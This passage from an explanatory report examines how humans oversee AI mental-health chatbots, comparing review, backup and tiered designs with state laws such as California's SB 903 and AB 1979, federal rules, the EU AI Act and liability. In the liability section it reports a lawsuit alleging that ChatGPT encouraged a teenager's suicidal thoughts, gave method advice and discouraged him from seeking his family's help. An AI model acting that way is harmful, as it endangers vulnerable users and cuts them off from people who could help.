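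Scult and colleagues believe that reviewing every output cannot work at scale. They argue that it takes too much time, removes most of the value of support at odd hours, and may even reduce safety, because people are poor at watching for rare errors. They would rather direct clinicians to the cases most likely to need them.

The calculation supports Grow Therapy's argument about the time needed to approve each reply. The argument is weaker against reading conversations afterwards, which would take the company's own therapists a few minutes a week. With the other starting values unchanged, the backup role is safer only if reviewers notice fewer than 42% of the people in danger, and nobody has measured how many they notice in practice. Grow Therapy also benefits if regulators and clinics accept that full review is impractical.

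### Matching the role to the risk

Daniel Barron, a psychiatrist and another of the six experts, would set the level of supervision task by task. Software could book appointments or give standard sleep advice with little supervision, but would need a lot for a diagnosis. Bignami, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Control*, similarly propose tiers of oversight in proportion to the harm a patient could suffer. Cross, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Therapy in the Age of Large Language Models*, would give some people with milder needs a partly automated service and keep therapists closely involved where treatment depends on trust, challenge or judgements about safety. They based their framework on theory and clinical experience, and present it for researchers to test.

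Combining the two designs could save a lot of staff time. Suppose a service can pick out a tenth of its conversations that contains half of the people in danger. Counsellors watch those 120 conversations live, and the other 1,080 have only a backup. If the alerts are also split evenly between the two groups, this arrangement takes about 17 staff hours a day, including the response to people in danger, and leads to contact with 6.4 of the 12. Compared with the backup role alone, each additional contact takes about five hours instead of 34.

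If the service picks the tenth no better than chance, the advantage disappears. It spends about 20 hours, contacts 5.3 people and again needs roughly 34 hours for each additional contact.

Sorting by task may be little better than chance for some dangers, because the same task can be safe for one person and harmful for another. Cross and colleagues give the example of exposure therapy, in which people gradually face what they fear. Software can explain the method and set the steps, but someone with post-traumatic stress disorder who lives in a high-crime neighbourhood may be right to avoid going out at night.

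The man who had not slept for a week would also start in the wrong tier, because he came with a sleep problem and Barron gives sleep advice as an example of a task for software alone. A tiered service would need to move him to a counsellor when he wrote that he did not see the point of any of it, and it would need a counsellor free at that hour. It could set a lower threshold for bringing in a counsellor than for making an emergency call, since a counsellor who joins a chat unnecessarily does much less harm than one who sends the police unnecessarily.

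## Which human role do laws and professional rules require?

The law may require a service to use a particular human role, regardless of how the service weighs staff time against missed harm. In the United States, most of these rules come from the states. Some states require a clinician to review and approve what AI produces in therapy, which is an integrated role. California and New York require operators of companion chatbots, which talk with users as a friend might, to refer suicidal users to crisis services. This is a form of backup that operators can usually provide without employing a clinician.

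### State laws on AI in therapy

The National Law Review compares state laws on whether a company may offer AI therapy to the public and how far a therapist may rely on AI in her own work.

| | Chatbots offered to the public | AI used by therapists |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | A company may offer a mental health chatbot but may not present it as a therapist | AI may produce recommendations and treatment plans if the clinician reviews and approves them |
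| Maine | Psychotherapy must come from a qualified professional | AI may produce recommendations and treatment plans if the clinician reviews and approves them |
| Illinois | Psychotherapy must come from a qualified professional | Similar to Maine, but AI may not detect emotions or mental states, even with approval |
| Rhode Island | Psychotherapy must come from a qualified professional | With limited exceptions, AI may not determine recommendations or treatment plans |
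| Nevada | A company may not offer a mental health chatbot or claim that AI can provide psychotherapy | Generally administrative tasks only |

Vermont also requires psychotherapy to come from a qualified professional. Tennessee only forbids companies from presenting AI as a therapist. Utah expressly permits mental health chatbots, provided they disclose that they are AI.

Suppose a tool reads a patient's sleep diary and proposes a later bedtime. A therapist in Colorado or Maine may use the proposal after reviewing and approving it. In Nevada she would have to work out the schedule herself, although software could book the next appointment. In Rhode Island the answer may depend on whether a proposal she is free to change "determines" the treatment plan.

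The Illinois ban on detecting mental states could cause problems for backup designs. A safety classifier is built to detect suicidal thinking, which is a mental state on any ordinary reading. If the ban covers classifiers, a therapist in Illinois could use AI to draft a treatment plan but not to warn her that a client is in danger. Lawmakers probably did not intend this, but Teladoc Health, a telehealth company, raised the same problem with a similar ban in an early draft of a California bill. According to a committee analysis reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026), Teladoc pointed out that another California law requires chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts.

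States can also influence the human role through payment rules. From January 2027, Colorado will prohibit health plans from paying for AI psychotherapy, so a company could lawfully offer a chatbot there but would have to find someone else to pay for it.

### What a "ban" on AI therapy covers

News reports often describe these laws as broader bans than they are. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada, but Colorado's law doesn't ban mental health chatbots and Tennessee's only restricts what companies may call them. Therapists in Illinois may use AI treatment plans that they approve, and therapists in Nevada may use AI for administrative work, but Chatlani, in *AI therapy chatbots draw new oversight as suicides raise alarm*, reports that both states have "completely banned" AI in behavioural health.

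The Office of Senator Steve Padilla also used the word "ban", in *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, to describe a bill that would have let clinicians use AI for many clinical tasks as long as the clinicians gave their approval.

These counts combine rules about advertising, who may provide therapy, and a clinician's own tools. A clinic in Colorado that relied on the headline might give up a drafting tool it may lawfully use. A company in Tennessee might wrongly conclude that it had to withdraw its chatbot, when it only had to stop calling it a therapist.

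### Companion chatbots and crisis referral

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts and self-harm. AP's *California governor vetoes bill to restrict kids’ access to AI chatbots* (2025) reports that operators must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. New York's law, as Chatlani describes it, similarly requires chatbots to detect possible self-harm and refer users to crisis hotlines. It also requires a reminder every three hours that the chatbot is not human.

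An operator can apparently comply with either law by displaying a hotline number. However, none of the people in crisis whom Ajmani and colleagues surveyed had contacted a helpline after talking to a chatbot. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, told AP that SB 243 provided "minimal protections", while OpenAI praised Newsom for signing it.

SB 243 may at least produce useful figures. The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom vetoes AI child protection bill amid tech industry opposition* (2025) reports that companies must tell the state's public health department about their self-harm protocols and crisis alerts. Those reports could show how often software issues these alerts. To learn whether anyone then received help, the state would also need to know how many users contacted a crisis service.

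In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that operators must assess risks and, in certain cases, notify parents if their child has threatened self-harm. Operators must also undergo independent child safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Notifying a parent alerts someone to the danger without waiting for the child to ask for help, but the parent may not know what to say and may be part of why the child is upset.

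California's AB 1609 requires large businesses to try in good faith to connect a customer to a human agent within 15 minutes of a request, according to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026). The law applies during business hours, covers customer service chatbots, and exempts hospitals' communications about care. Someone who tells a companion chatbot that he wants to die may therefore have a less clear right to a prompt human reply than someone disputing a bill.

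### The rule in SB 903

Padilla also wrote SB 903, the bill to which Teladoc objected. He introduced it in January 2026 to regulate AI in psychotherapy, which the bill defined as services to diagnose or treat a mental health or substance use disorder. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), a licensed professional would have had to review and approve AI's work before a service could let it do any of five things:

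1. Make therapeutic decisions.
2. Talk with patients as part of diagnosis or treatment, unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared the tool for that use and it complied with federal health privacy law.
3. Generate recommendations, assessment results, diagnoses or treatment plans.
4. Detect emotions or mental states.
5. Carry out triage or screening, which meant judging how urgently someone needed psychotherapy, and of what kind.

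Some uses needed no approval. Software could schedule appointments or suggest that a distressed person see a professional. It could also give someone a standard questionnaire, score it and send the result to a clinician, as long as it did not use the answers to make any decision about the person.

A therapy app in which a counsellor approves each reply would easily have met the rule. A therapy chatbot with only an on-call clinician would have needed FDA clearance. The rule is less clear about a service whose clinicians read conversations the next morning. The list of exceptions refers to "prior review and approval", but the main rule omits the word "prior", so a company could have argued that later approval was enough. The bill also did not define an adequate review, so a quick click might have satisfied it as written, even though physicians' approval rarely improved the AI's diagnoses in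 the g-AMIE simulation.

The bill would have allowed most chatbots that people use for emotional support to continue operating. It exempted peer support and publicly available self-help materials, and its definition of therapeutic communication excluded general wellness advice. It would have stopped companies from advertising a companion chatbot as therapy or letting it claim to be a therapist. But a general chatbot that offered tips on caffeine, without claiming to treat insomnia, would probably not have needed a clinician.

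### Supporters and opponents

Three professional and provider associations and the National Union of Healthcare Workers sponsored the bill. In a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026), the state's psychologists and family therapists argued that AI lacks clinical judgement and ethical accountability, and cannot reliably notice the subtle cues that experienced clinicians detect. A licensing board can also discipline a licensed professional but not a chatbot.

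The union was particularly concerned about intake, where software can determine what care someone is offered before a clinician has met them. A CalMatters story carried by WTOP reports that the union had complained to state regulators about an online screening tool at the health company Kaiser Permanente. The tool recommends care instantly after patients fill in a multiple-choice questionnaire, and the union argued that nobody could be reading the answers that quickly. Kaiser replied that the tool does not use AI to diagnose patients or make clinical decisions. It was unclear whether SB 903 would have covered the tool.

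The sponsors had an interest in the outcome because their members would have done the reviewing and one of the bill's aims was to protect clinicians from replacement. Many opponents had commercial interests. They included Teladoc, the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, which represents technology companies. TechNet's Robert Boykin said the bill put a "clinician bottleneck" in front of tools that help patients reach care faster, at a time when every county in California lacked behavioural health workers.

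The state's hospital and medical associations also opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it. They argued that licensing law already prohibited AI from practising psychotherapy, and that the bill would restrict screening tools that support a clinician's judgement. ATA Action, which lobbies for telehealth, wanted clinicians to be able to use mood-tracking tools between sessions.

The Medical Board of California stayed neutral on Padilla's bill (*Legislative Analysis*, 2026), while the California Board of Behavioral Sciences offered to support it if lawmakers amended it (*Bill Analysis*, 2026). The Medical Board had earlier asked for evidence on how the Illinois law, on which Padilla modelled his bill, had affected people there. It doubted that enough time had passed to tell.

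Padilla made several concessions. The June version banned AI outright from detecting emotions and from screening patients, and July's amendments allowed both with a professional's approval. The final text also contained the exceptions for questionnaires and scheduling. These changes did not satisfy all the opponents, but LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records that the bill passed the Assembly by 74 votes to 1 on August 30 and the Senate by 40 to 0 the next day. (Padilla's office gave the Assembly vote as 71 to 4.)

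### The veto of September 30

Newsom vetoed SB 903 on September 30, 2026. According to Holland & Knight's summary of his message, he thought the bill's definitions were so broad that they would harm legitimate clinical tools not intended to replace psychotherapy. He objected in particular to "requiring routine screening determinations to receive direct approval", according to The National Law Review. He supported the bill's aims and invited a narrower version.

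His objection is strongest for standard questionnaires. Suppose 1,000 people a week complete one, and a clinician takes two minutes to approve each decision. The approvals would take 33 hours a week, about one full-time post. If the software applies a fixed cut-off to the score, the clinician, who sees the same answers, will usually reach the same decision.

The case for approval is stronger when software interprets what people write in their own words, because the software may miss hints. A narrower bill could exempt decisions based on fixed scores and require approval of the rest.

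Padilla has promised to reintroduce the legislation. The next session convenes on December 7, 2026, and Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor will probably decide whether to sign any new bill. Lawmakers could override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, a margin SB 903 easily exceeded when it passed, but GovBuddy describes overrides as rare. A narrower bill has succeeded after a veto before. In 2025, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept most companion chatbots away from children, because he considered it too broad, and he signed the narrower Adam's Law less than a year later.

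### What California enacted instead

On the day of the veto, Newsom signed AB 1979. From January 2027, the law will require health facilities, clinics and physicians to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider exercises independent clinical judgement whenever AI decision support informs a patient's care. It will also bar them from letting AI independently perform clinical functions reserved for licensed professionals, or letting it direct unlicensed staff in performing them. A violation will count as unprofessional conduct, which the Medical Board and other professional boards can punish.

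AB 1979 therefore requires an integrated human role for many decisions in clinics without requiring anyone to approve every output. The boards will have to decide which steps are reasonable. A clinic might argue that a sign-off button is enough, while a board might expect evidence that clinicians sometimes reject the AI's advice. Routine screening could also remain disputed, because the law does not settle whether sorting new patients by questionnaire score is reserved for a professional.

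A companion law, SB 503, requires healthcare providers to monitor AI decision support for effects that disadvantage patients because of characteristics such as race, sex or age. A clinician who approves one recommendation at a time could easily miss a pattern across patients, so this duty calls for human-on-the-loop supervision.

Newsom vetoed another bill, AB 2575, which would have protected clinicians from retaliation for overriding an AI tool or for relying on one. He objected that its evidence standard was impractical and that the state's labor commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge such disputes. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) notes that clinicians keep their professional judgement but lack the proposed protections for disagreeing with an algorithm. A counsellor whose manager expects her to approve 40 drafts an hour may find it hard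 to exercise the independent judgement that AB 1979 requires.

### Federal rules

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. The order cannot by itself repeal state laws, and states have continued to pass new ones.

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disorder. The exemption for some clinical decision support software covers only tools for professionals, so a chatbot that treats depression would not qualify. A wellness app that makes no medical claims can often avoid FDA review, which gives companies a reason to describe their products as coaching or companionship.

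In November 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. The agency had not yet authorised any. It asked the panel to consider a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor could prescribe to an adult with depression, then versions for use without a prescription and by children. The panel's advice does not bind the FDA, and the meeting did not create a rule on human oversight. A prescription requirement would ensure that a clinician decided which patients used the chatbot, but not that anyone monitored the conversations afterwards.

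Under its TEMPO pilot, the FDA plans not to enforce some requirements, which can include authorisation before sale, while selected companies collect data on how their devices perform. The devices are for patients in a Medicare programme that covers several chronic conditions, including depression and anxiety. The FDA announced the participants in July 2026. Data from the pilot could help show whether a device works, but they will be of little use for judging the value of human oversight unless companies also record what clinicians did and compare different oversight arrangements.

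### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which laws on AI seldom mention. Under another article, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

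Oversight must suit the system's risk, autonomy and context, so the Act does not require approval of every output. Live monitoring could satisfy Article 14. A backup role perhaps could too, though an on-call clinician may find it hard to reverse advice that a patient has already followed. High-risk systems include many AI medical devices and systems for triaging emergency patients. A companion chatbot that makes no medical claims may fall outside this category, much as it can avoid FDA review in the United States.

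These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as emergency triage, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Guidance from the American Psychological Association

In its 2025 ethical guidance, the American Psychological Association tells practising psychologists to use AI to support their judgement and to remain responsible for final decisions. This favours an integrated human role when psychologists use AI tools themselves, but doesn't require a particular design. The association also warns the public not to treat chatbots as a replacement for care from a qualified professional.

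In late 2024, the American Psychological Association urged the Federal Trade Commission to act on "entertainment" chatbots that present themselves as therapists. It argued that the laws against unqualified people posing as psychologists should also apply to chatbots. California adopted a similar principle in AB 489, a 2025 law that prohibits AI products from implying that a licensed professional is providing their advice.

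A court or licensing board may consult professional guidance when deciding what a competent psychologist should have done, even though the guidance is not law. A psychologist who let a chatbot treat her clients without checking on them could struggle to defend that choice.

### Who answers for harm

In the United States, someone who sues for negligence generally has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to meet it, and caused the injury by that failure. These rules are much older than AI, and courts have not settled how they apply to most of the oversight arrangements in use.

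Suppose the counsellor approves the draft about caffeine, and the man who has not slept for a week attempts suicide that night. He could argue that a competent counsellor would have noticed the second half of his message and asked about suicide. Because she approved the draft, his claim would be much like any other malpractice claim, and her employer would usually be liable for her mistake too. It would be a weak defence to say that the AI wrote the draft, because her job was to check it.

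He might also sue the company that developed the software. Under a 2025 California law, AB 316, developers cannot escape liability by claiming that their AI acted autonomously. But the company could still argue that the counsellor's failure to correct the draft was a "superseding cause", a later event that breaks the link between the original mistake and the injury. AB 2575, which was vetoed, would have barred developers and healthcare organisations from making this argument. Courts have yet to decide when it will succeed.

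If the classifier misses the man's message and no clinician sees it, he has no clinician's decision to challenge. He would have to sue the service or the developer, perhaps for using a classifier that missed too many cases, though no court has established how many is too many. He might instead argue that the chatbot was a defective product, which can make its manufacturer liable without proof of carelessness. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a product claim against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed, but the preliminary ruling did not decide whether the company was liable.

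Adam Raine's parents have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him advice on methods and discouraged him from seeking help from his family. The Assembly committee described the case as still pending in July 2026. SB 243 also lets people harmed by a violation in California sue a companion chatbot's operator for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. An operator that followed its protocol and displayed a hotline number might have a good defence to that claim, even if the user never called.

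The law is also unsettled for a clinician who receives an alert but does not reach the user in time. A treating therapist already owes her client a duty of care, so a missed alert could support a malpractice claim. A company's on-call counsellor may never have spoken to the user, and a court would have to decide whether the alert alone created a duty of care. The counsellor might also depend on software her employer chose. SB 903 would have protected professionals from discipline for violations caused solely by a tool their employer required, but it would not have prevented a patient from suing them.

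Companies may respond to this uncertainty by leaving human staff out of the process. If a service promises a call from a counsellor and the call does not come, users can cite that specific promise, whereas displaying a hotline number commits the service to less. Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by requiring every service that offers mental health support to provide a minimum human response, or by protecting services that make reasonable, documented attempts to reach a user.
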